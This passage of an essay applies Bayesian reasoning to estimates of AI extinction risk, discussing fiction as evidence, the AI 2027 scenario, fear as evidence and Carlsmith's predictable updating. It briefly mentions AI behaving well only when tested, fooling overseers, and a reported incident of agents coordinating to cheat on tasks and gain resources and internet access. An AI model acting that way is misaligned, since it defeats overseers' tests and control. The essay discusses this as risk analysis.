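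Yudkowsky also objects that people discuss a possibility because a film depicted it. He describes the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". Each bit halves the odds, so this one starts at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Raising the odds to 1 to 4 takes 98 bits of evidence, and raising them from there to 8 to 1 takes five more. Nearly all the evidence is needed to justify considering that future rather than countless others, and someone who begins with the film has skipped that step.

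Fiction can also make people worry too little. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they wouldn't be fun to watch, although this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robots. A person who gets their idea of AI from films may therefore expect a long war that humans can win, and estimate the risk of extinction too low. A story with a likelihood ratio of 1 isn't evidence for or against what it depicts, so the right response is to ignore it.

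### When the author knows something

Yudkowsky's point about Vinge allows for one exception. If an author has relevant knowledge, their decision to write a frightening scenario can be a form of testimony.

Suppose 30% of AI company employees who have seen serious problems at work later publish a disaster scenario, compared with 10% of those who have seen none. If such problems are a sure sign of coming disaster, a scenario from an employee has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a credence of 5% to 13.6%. If 25% of the employees who have seen no serious problems would also publish one, because it brings attention or a book contract, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the credence rises only to 5.9%. In practice both ratios would be smaller, because such problems are a less reliable sign of disaster.

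People often have other motives for making predictions. The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people make them as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. One of his examples is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised the forecasts that came true, although his Newtonian methods didn't work especially well.

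Testimony also counts as evidence only once. If Evan Hubinger wrote a novel about AI killing everyone, readers who already knew his estimate of that risk would learn nothing more from the fact that he wrote it, though they might learn something from the reasons in it.

### Learning without new facts

A scenario can also give readers good reason to change a credence even if it contains no testimony or new facts. It may answer the thought "I can't see how it could happen", expose a contradiction between the reader's credences, or describe a route to disaster that they had overlooked. None of these would help an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who has already considered every possibility, knows everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradicts themselves. Real people are not like this, so philosophers have had to adjust Bayesian theory to fit them.

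*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) discusses a case from physics. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit. The drift clearly supported the theory, even though astronomers had known about it for over half a century. Since everyone was already certain of the drift, its probability was 1 whether or not the theory was true, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the drift should have given the theory no support.

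Garber answered that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory *implied* the drift. Standard Bayesian theory can't represent such a discovery, because it requires people to be certain of every logical truth from the start. Garber found this absurd. He thought that not knowing the first prime number above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress has. He proposed treating "this theory implies that observation" as an ordinary statement that a person can be unsure of, and proved that someone can do this without making their credences inconsistent. They can then update on discovering an implication just as they would on learning a fact.

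Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Garber's method has serious internal problems and that the puzzle about Mercury has an orthodox Bayesian solution. But he is objecting to the method, and it would be odd to conclude from this that working something out should never change anyone's mind.

A reader of an AI scenario can be in a similar position. Suppose they know that companies train AI systems to complete tasks, that a system can't complete a task once somebody switches it off, and that the companies are racing each other. They have never worked out whether these facts together would lead to a loss of control. They think there is a one in six chance that they would, and put the risk of extinction at 20% if so and 2% if not. Their overall credence is

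1/6 × 20% + 5/6 × 2% = 5%

Then they read a scenario that goes through the steps, check each one, and decide that the chance is one in three. Their credence should rise to 8%, although they have learned no new fact about AI. If they had found a mistake in the reasoning instead, it should have fallen towards 2%. Checking the steps justifies the change, so a reader who merely enjoyed the story has no reason to make it.

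### "I can't see how it could happen"

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sorts arguments about AI risk into layers. The first layer is the objections that occur to people straight away, the second is the standard replies, and so on. In January 2025 he had a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments. He tells others who dismiss the risk for such reasons that answers exist, and that they need "answers to those answers".

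Suppose someone would have put the risk at 5%, but lowered it to 1% because they couldn't think of any way for software to kill people. If a scenario then describes a believable way, they should return to about 5%. They have no reason to go to 20%, because the scenario only removed an argument against the danger, and the 5% already reflected everything else they knew.

Answering an initial objection may leave a stronger one unanswered. For example, someone who learns how an AI could acquire something like wants can still doubt that it could defeat eight billion people.

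### Credences that contradict each other

Some people give extinction a very low probability but give much higher probabilities to the steps that would lead to it. Suppose a person gives a 60% chance that AI systems will outperform humans at everything by 2050, a 30% chance that such systems would then have goals that conflict with human survival, and a 50% chance that they would win the conflict. Together these imply a risk of at least 9%. If the same person puts extinction at 1%, they may notice the contradiction when they read a scenario that goes through the steps in order.

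They have to change something, but not necessarily the 1%. They may be more confident that humanity will survive than they are in any of the three other numbers, and decide that 50% was far too high for the last step. Garber makes a similar point about people who discover that one thing implies another. If they only have to make their credences consistent again, they can raise, lower or keep their credence in the hypothesis.

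### Overlooked routes

Ordinary Bayesian learning shortens the list of possibilities, because each observation rules some of them out, but thinking of something new makes the list longer. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not reaching a continent he had never imagined. They propose that probability should shift from the old possibilities to the new ones in a way that keeps the old ones' relative probabilities the same.

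Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance to extinction by the routes they know and 95% to survival. A scenario introduces another route, and they give it 2%. By the proportional rule, the old possibilities shrink to 4.9% and 93.1%, and the total risk is 4.9% + 2% = 6.9%. The same total results from leaving the known routes at 5% and giving the new one a 2% chance of happening in the cases where they fail:

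5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9%

So even a good scenario that reveals a completely new danger should have a modest effect unless the danger is a likely one.

A new route may not change the estimate at all. A careful forecaster who says 5% has probably reserved some of that for routes nobody has thought of, in what philosophers call a *catch-all*. If 2 of the 5 percentage points were for such routes, the new one may account for part of those 2 points, and the total can stay at 5%. The experiments on support theory suggest that most people don't leave enough room for what they haven't listed, so the rise to 6.9% is probably more realistic for an ordinary reader than for an expert.

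Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the proportional rule doesn't always hold, because a new possibility can change the relative likelihood of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. You have no new information about that evening, but an affair now seems less likely than before, relative to an innocent friendship.

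The same thing can happen with AI, and it can change an estimate more than adding a route does. Suppose a reader put the risk at 17%, then lowered it to 5% because AI systems had behaved well in safety tests, which seemed four times as likely if the systems were safe as if they were dangerous. The reader then comes across a scenario in which a dangerous AI behaves well because it knows it is being tested. If they decide that a dangerous system would pass the tests as easily as a safe one, the tests are no longer evidence of safety, and they should return to 17%. An innocent explanation for an alarming incident, like the surprise party, would instead lower the estimate.

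There is no agreed rule for such cases. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, recommends working out how the list of possibilities has changed before assigning credences. Schipper (2025) shows that a person with slight doubts about their original credences may also depart from the proportional rule, and may even abandon those credences. This seems reasonable for extinction estimates, which most people hold loosely, but it also gives easily swayed readers an excuse to start their estimates over after every new story.

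### Who chose which scenarios to write

A reader who has just learned of an overlooked danger has usually not looked as hard for overlooked safeguards. If they then look and find some that would prevent a fifth of the catastrophes, their estimate falls from 6.9% to about 5.5%, only half a percentage point above the original.

The difference grows if they keep reading only one kind of story. The table starts from 5% and assumes that each new route has a 2% chance of happening if all the others fail, and that each safeguard cuts the total by a fifth.

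| What the reader learns about | Resulting credence |
|---|---|
| Five new routes to catastrophe | 14.1% |
| Five new safeguards | 1.6% |
| All ten | 4.6% |

Each step in the first two rows is correct, and every scenario may be honest and well argued, but the final credences differ by a factor of almost nine because the readers happened to read different scenarios. Someone who knows they have seen only one side should correct for that by looking for the other, or at least by assuming that it exists.

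Writers have reasons to prefer disasters. Campaigners want to warn people, and a story in which regulators notice a problem and fix it within a few months is dull. Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest and publish optimistic stories, so the bias in what a person reads depends partly on the source.

One way to limit the effect of selection is to decide, before reading a scenario, what has to go wrong. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses an approach in which humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds: technical progress stalls, society stops the development of dangerous AI, the systems have acceptable goals, or people can detect and disable the ones that don't. The chance of doom is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each of these four chances is 50%, the total is 6.25%. A persuasive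 story about an AI that fools its overseers might raise the fourth to 80%, and the total to 10%. The story shouldn't change the other three, however frightening it is, unless it contains reasons that bear on them.

### Whether imagining something can teach anything

All this assumes that readers can tell a believable route from one that is merely well told. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Use*, Kind and Kung (2016) ask how people can learn about the world through the same imagination they use to escape from it. Amy Kind, in 3:16 AM's *The Compatibilist Imagination*, separates "transcendent" uses of imagination, such as daydreaming or reading a novel, from "instructive" uses, such as planning. She answers the puzzle in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016), arguing that imagining can support a belief when people restrict it by what they know about the world. For example, a person wondering whether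 a sofa will fit through a door has to imagine the sofa at its real size.

Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, are more sceptical. They cite experiments in which people predicted the path of an object shot out of a curved tube. Many, including some with a background in physics, expected it to keep curving, but it goes straight. If imagination misleads people about something this simple, it deserves little trust about a world with superhuman AI, where nobody has experience to correct it.

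They also argue that when constraints make imagining reliable, the knowledge comes from the constraints, and the mental picture adds nothing. This seems right for AI scenarios. A reader can therefore test the higher estimate by rewriting the story as a plain list of claims, with no characters or scenery, and checking whether the estimate still seems justified. If it doesn't, it probably depended on the picture.

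However, Kinberg and Levy accept that imagination is good at *raising* possibilities, and they think this can help justify a belief as well as discover one. Someone who has tried hard to think of other explanations and found none has better grounds for their view than someone who never tried.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they become superintelligent. The story has a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

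AI 2027 differs from a film in ways that matter for its likelihood ratio. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, so the scenario is partly testimony from a former insider. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they weren't aiming for any particular ending and that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and did it again, using trend data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. These are the sort of constraints Kind has in mind. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the result to make it more engaging, which presumably made it more persuasive but no more accurate.

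They give two main reasons for writing in such detail. Describing the whole picture makes people notice questions and connections they had missed, or realise that something is more or less likely than they thought, which is close to Garber's kind of learning. Concrete predictions also let everyone check later who was right.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

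| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | At most about 2 months |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them | Broadly correct |

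The forecasters' own expectations have moved in both directions. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though the middle of their range was later. During 2025, they moved their estimates later. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over a company's software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

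The biggest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

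This record is better than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had predicted too little. Superforecasters, whose extinction estimates were among the lowest in the 2022 tournament, had underestimated progress the most.

Critics have objected to the way the Project graded itself. One commenter on the February results pointed out that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often, so it was hard to see how that prediction could fail. Another doubted the grade for how much AI speeds up research, because hardly anyone had measured it properly. The Project itself found an error in one of its original graphs. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete had grown at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104%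 of the pace its model actually implied.

A bigger limitation is that most of the predictions checked so far are about the speed of progress and come from the part of the story that both endings share. A company's revenue in 2025, for example, is equally probable under the slowdown ending and the race ending, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives no evidence about which of the two will happen.

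The record can still affect an extinction estimate indirectly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, and that the risk of extinction is 15% if it does and 2.5% if it doesn't. Their overall credence is 3% + 2% = 5%. If the events of 2026 convince them that the chance of an early arrival is 60%, the total becomes 9% + 1% = 10%. This change is large and reasonable, but it comes from evidence about the speed of AI research. Someone who saw the same measurements and never read *AI 2027* should change their mind by about as much. The scenario's story about dangerous AI would have to justify the 15%, and nothing so far has tested that figure as directly as events have tested the revenue predictions.

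### Scenarios as planning tools

Harford thinks scenarios are useful for a different purpose. He retells a story from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from machines the company didn't sell, such as laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still not have helped them. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer".

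He has the same doubt about p(doom), and asks whether exchanging estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a disaster. Two people who agree on 10% may have different dangers in mind, such as an engineered disease and an AI that copies itself out of a company's computers. The first calls for controls on laboratories that make DNA and the second for better computer security, so a government that knows only the number can't tell which it needs.

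A scenario also doesn't need to be as accurate for planning as it does for forecasting. A fire drill is worthwhile even if the real fire starts in a different room. Similarly, it hardly matters to a planner that the details of a scenario are almost certainly wrong. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, notes that sudden breaks with present trends are common and do much to shape the future, and planners who only extrapolate those trends will miss them.

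But planners still need probabilities, because they have limited money and must decide whether to spend it on laboratories or computer security. If they prepared equally for every story, their spending on each risk would depend on how many stories people wrote about it. Harford himself sees some value in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people or costs a billion pounds, because people can observe whether these happen and may learn something about the larger risks. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers can ask experts for other kinds of judgement besides a probability, since there is so little data behind the probabilities.

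By this standard the plane comparison is a poor scenario. It leaves out how the plane would crash, so an engineer who took it seriously still wouldn't know which part to inspect.

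## Whether fear should change a credence

A scenario that contains no evidence about AI can still frighten a reader, who may then wonder whether the fear itself is evidence. People sometimes notice a danger before they can explain it. An experienced nurse, for example, may rightly feel uneasy about a patient whose readings all look normal. But a nervous passenger may also feel sure that a safe plane is about to crash. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these cases is more like the fear of a new technology.

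### Mistake or moral insight

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible laws will follow statistical evidence instead of public opinion. He added in his essay on probability neglect that institutions should keep unfounded fears from deciding policy. But he also sees a use for fear. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he points out that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of a time when things really went wrong, so frightening examples can correct neglect as well as cause hysteria. We first need other evidence, however, to tell whether people are neglecting the danger or exaggerating it, and there are no statistics on extinction by AI.

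In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's values, and they opposed his wish to leave decisions to experts insulated from politics. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued that cultural outlooks also shape experts' judgements of risk, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids dismissing the public's judgements as faulty reasoning.

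The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further, arguing that emotions help people notice the moral features of a risk. Indignation, for example, can alert someone that the people in danger never agreed to the risk, or that somebody else gets the benefits. A calculation of expected deaths leaves out both facts. *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a puzzle for researchers, who credit ordinary people with important insights into the ethics of risk but consider the emotions behind those insights irrational. It also criticises Slovic for treating "risk as feeling" as something that analysis has to correct.

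These are good reasons to listen to frightened people when deciding which risks are acceptable, but they give little support for using fear to estimate probability. A reader who is angry that companies are putting everyone on the plane has noticed a real wrong, but that anger doesn't change the 10% chance of a crash. Kahan and Slovic's argument even counts against treating fear as evidence of probability. If people fear a technology because of their cultural outlook, they would probably fear it whether or not it was dangerous.

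### Whether feelings can justify beliefs

In *Feeling Rational* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that reason and emotion are not opposites. He thinks a feeling is rational if it rests on well-founded beliefs, so someone with good grounds for expecting a disaster ought to be afraid. On this view, feelings should follow from beliefs. Letting fear change the estimate risks a loop in which a 5% estimate frightens someone, the fear leads them to raise it to 10%, and the higher estimate frightens them more.

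Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. They think people can perceive that a dog is dangerous by fearing it, just as they can perceive that it is brown by seeing it. Michael Brady disagrees in *Emotional Insight* (2013). Seeing the dog is normally a good reason to think it is brown, he argues, but being afraid of it is a poor reason to think it is dangerous. People who feel afraid usually look for a reason, and Brady thinks fear is useful because it keeps their attention on the dog until they notice its bared teeth or its wagging tail. If they see bared teeth, the teeth rather than the fear justify believing that the dog is dangerous.

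A feeling can also persist after the search is over. Tamar Gendler introduced the word *alief* for an automatic reaction that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where visitors tremble although they believe it will hold them. If they doubted the glass, they wouldn't have stepped onto it. Similarly, a person can believe that AI is probably safe and still feel dread, or believe there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone and feel nothing.

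### A reliability test for fear

We can use Bayes' rule to assess fear as evidence, just as we would a smoke alarm. We need to know how often a person feels this sort of fear when a danger is real, and how often they feel it when there is none. The table shows how much the fear should change the credence of two readers who both start at 5%.

| Afraid when the danger is real | Afraid when there is no danger | Credence if afraid | Credence if calm |
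|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 30% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

The first reader is afraid of almost everything, so their fear is barely evidence of danger. The second is afraid much more selectively, so their fear should raise their estimate. But if fear is evidence of danger, its absence must be evidence of safety, so the second reader should drop below 1% if AI doesn't frighten them. Someone who raises their estimate when a story scares them should also lower it when a story doesn't.

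The nurse can find out her own numbers because she learns within days what happened to each patient, but nobody can do this for extinction. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) shares Shendruk's objection to Hubinger's estimate and adds that no established field has a track record of predicting such an event.

A person could, however, estimate one of the two numbers from history. No technology has wiped out humanity so far, so the rate of false alarms is, in principle, the share of past technologies that people feared would do so. The other rate, how often people fear a technology that does cause extinction, can never be observed, but it can't be higher than 100%, which limits how far fear can raise a credence. If fear appears in 80% of safe cases, its likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, and it can raise a credence of 5% to no more than 6.2%. If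 it appears in 30% of safe cases, the limit is 14.9%. For fear alone to raise a credence from 5% to 50%, it would have to appear in no more than about one in 19 safe cases.

Smaller AI accidents could help a little in testing whether fear is a guide to risk. If the people who felt most uneasy in 2023 were also best at predicting which AI systems would deceive their users or break into other computers, their unease would count as some evidence. But being right about break-ins is weak evidence of being right about extinction.

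A reader who has already raised their estimate on hearing Hubinger's figure shouldn't raise it again because the figure frightens them, since that would count the same evidence twice. The experts' estimates may also rest partly on feeling. Geoffrey Hinton said that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A reader who raises an average of expert estimates because of their own dread may therefore be adding one gut feeling to several others.

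### When the gut response is missing

Joe Carlsmith worried about the opposite mistake, feeling too little about a danger you can see coming. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes hearing about AI risk at a picnic in 2013 and laughing. He later found the arguments strong, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured nuclear war as flames and charred cities, but AI risk as tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. Late one night, he asked someone in his office how to imagine an AI killing them, and the person answered "whirling knives".

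Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He came to trust that inference less after thinking about other cases where people's feelings lag behind what they know. Young men, for example, have often gone to war excitedly. If asked, some of them would have said that the trenches would be unpleasant and that they would probably see friends die, but they didn't feel what that meant until they got there. He also quotes Katja Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet.

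He noticed the same lag in his own reactions to AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still shaken when he tried the latest ones. In 2022 a friend said that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. A few months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the experiment, he felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself, although he had already considered such an experiment very likely.

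These are convincing examples of feelings arriving late, but they don't show that anyone's credence was too low. A soldier who predicted the casualties correctly learns how bad a casualty is when he sees the bodies, but he has no reason to raise his prediction. Carlsmith's other main example, a patient who grasps their own mortality only on seeing the scans, has the same limitation, since the patient was always going to die (though they do learn roughly when). Carlsmith needed a different argument to show that a missing feeling can distort a probability.

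### The GPT-6 example

He wrote soon after the release of GPT-4, and imagined somebody who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their credence today should therefore be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is years away, and this person doesn't feel now what they will feel when they use it. When asked how worried they would be by a scary smart GPT-6, they guess 20% instead of 50%, and their answer comes out as

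80% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 18%

The arithmetic is correct both times. The person reaches 18% only because they have misjudged their own future opinion.

Somebody could make money from this mistake. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. The person agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect it to be worth only $20 to them in that case. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they think the ticket is worth $50. If they then buy it back for $45, they have lost $15 whether or not doom happens.

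Carlsmith found the same problem in the 5% estimate from his report on power-seeking AI. Dividing it by the 65% chance he gave that someone would build sufficiently powerful systems gives a risk of 7.7% once such systems exist. This implied that if he saw machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that people would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate.

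### How far a credence can be expected to rise

The GPT-6 example relies on *conservation of expected evidence*, the principle that a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If they expect to be more worried later, on average, they should be more worried already.

Carlsmith infers from this that people should give at most a 1-in-x chance to their credence ever rising to x times its present level. Suppose a person's credence is c, q is the probability that it will one day reach x × c, and they stop revising it if it does. Their average final credence is then at least q × x × c, because it can't be below zero in the other cases. This average has to equal c, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

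The limit is very strict for people with tiny estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he later called even that too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense at all. Anyone with that estimate should expect at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching 1%. If they also think it quite likely that AI will become very impressive, and that an impressive AI would worry them a bit, their credences are inconsistent.

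The same holds for a sceptic who says the risk is under one in a thousand until a journal like Nature publishes the argument for it. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their credence to 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.1% to their present credence, so it can't be under one in a thousand. The rule also limits pessimists. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, which leaves a 0.01% chance of survival. He should give at most a 1% chance to ever raising his estimate of survival to 1%.

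Carlsmith doesn't want people to apply this rule mechanically. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The person says one in 10⁵⁰, then reconsiders and says one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, the chance of a revision this large was less than one in a billion, but the person had only made up two very small numbers. Someone who gave 0.1% last year and now has good reasons for 10% should also say "oops" and move to 10%, rather than keep the new estimate low to stay consistent with the old one.

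### Why a predictable rise can be rational

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move, because only the probability-weighted average of their possible future credences has to equal their current one. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, can be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

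Carlsmith generally expects evidence to move people towards the truth, so those who think doom is unlikely should mostly expect to become calmer. If they keep getting more worried, something may be wrong with their estimates. Grace gave him an example of an exception. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. Your credence will probably rise, because there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and move to 10%, but the 20% chance that you will see the sign and move to zero keeps the average at 8%.

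Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive and probably be safe is in a similar position. They should expect to become somewhat more worried as AI improves, and less worried later if nothing terrible happens. But in the waterfall example, seeing no sign justifies a rise of only two points. Someone who goes from 8% to 50% must have learned something else or misjudged the river from the start.

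Some people online advise anyone whose estimate keeps creeping up to stop creeping and "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* explains why this can be a mistake. Imagine that either someone finds a way to make AI safe or there is a catastrophe, and that each year without a solution makes the catastrophe slightly more probable. To put numbers on it, suppose there is a 5% chance that a solution arrives in each of the next 19 years and a 5% chance that it never does. After ten years without a solution, the credence in catastrophe should be 10%, and after 18 years it should be 50%. It rises every year, yet a person who jumped to the end of the trend in the first year would be badly wrong, because 95% of the time a solution arrives and the credence falls to zero. (The example also reaches Carlsmith's limit exactly. The chance that the credence ever doubles to 10%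 is a half, and the chance that it rises tenfold to 50% is a tenth.)

A comment under the same post gives another reason not to follow a trend. If people announce one after another that they have become worried, a listener may raise their estimate a little each time, even though the announcements are all reactions to the same evidence. Someone who starts at 5% and treats ten announcements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, ends up at 33%. If the evidence behind all ten deserves a ratio of 2 in total, they should lower their estimate to 9.5% instead of raising it further. This overcounting could easily have happened to people who followed the news in September 2026, when several well-known researchers said within days of each other that they agreed with Jacob Coxon.

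### What people said once GPT-6 existed

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that the model meaningfully approximates artificial general intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Most people who read Carlsmith's example in 2023 would probably call the model scary smart, so anyone who filled in numbers then can now compare them with what they actually think.

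Carlsmith had raised his estimate well before then. In November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, he put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. He attributed some of his pessimism to having worked in detail through the most promising safety plan he knew of and found it nowhere near good enough. That explanation did not involve a frightening encounter with a new model.

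Paul Christiano gave one of the highest recent estimates. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano also gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The 50% is conditional, so it isn't his overall estimate. Its match with the 50% in Carlsmith's example is a coincidence.

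Some estimates have stayed the same or fallen. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% is unchanged from before GPT-6. In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* featured the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, whose estimate had come down to 5%. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, another writer reports a fall from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years, and openly attributes it to vibes. A handful of public statements can't show whether people in general became more worried, but they do show that a closer look at advanced AI doesn't frighten everyone into a higher estimate.

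*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a frank account of someone coming to feel a risk they had already put a number on. The writer works for an organisation concerned with AI safety and used to say 5% to 15%, but privately didn't believe that anything extreme would happen. They had scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape from a laboratory in the middle of a test. Then the Hugging Face incident became public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. The writer now thinks the world is heading for a serious loss of control unless society responds, which they think it probably will.

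They say the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer". But they also learned facts they hadn't expected, including that one model had reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat. Someone who thought such an event was ridiculous should raise their estimate after it happens, whether or not they feel afraid. Carlsmith had less reason to be shaken by language models, because he had predicted that they would improve.

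### Whether to trust the later fear

The GPT-6 example shows that 20% now and 50% later don't fit together, but not which is wrong, as Carlsmith himself points out. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because they will have learned nothing about the plane by then. Philosophers who think people should generally defer to their future credences make similar exceptions for someone who expects to be drunk or brainwashed.

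Carlsmith says that choosing between his present and later self is a judgement call, and that he usually trusts the later one, who will have seen more. He compares a journalist who has the right casualty count with a soldier who knows what a casualty means. This comparison again concerns how bad an outcome is, and the journalist is still the better source on how many people died. A better argument for trusting the later self is that the present one may never have thought carefully about what a frighteningly smart AI could do. Using one may prompt a person to work out consequences that they could have worked out earlier, and that can justify a higher credence. But if they have already done that thinking and only the fear is new, it gives them no more reason to raise their credence than it gives the nervous passenger.

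The later self may also be caught up in other people's alarm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people in the debate became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Such measures would hurt his company, but the risk he describes is real. Carlsmith published his essay in the middle of that period.

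One compromise is to discount the later fear in advance. Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example expects to feel 50% sure of doom but thinks they would say 30% after a week to calm down. They can use 30% instead, which gives 80% × 30% + 20% × 10% = 26%, between the two original answers. Another compromise is to write down beforehand what would change their mind and by how much, as *Some of my predictable updates on AI* does. If their estimate later jumps without any of those things happening, the cause is probably their mood.

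Carlsmith also insists that the trust has to work both ways. If he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he wants to count that as a sign that he is missing something now. But he warns that people get used to things quickly. Someone who watches an AI do what once seemed terrifying, while their daily life stays the same, may conclude that it can't have been the thing to fear.

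His own worry changes from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations stand out at different times. If that is right, a person shouldn't adopt the estimate from their most frightened day or their calmest one. An average over many days would probably reflect more of what they know.

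### The cost of trying to feel it

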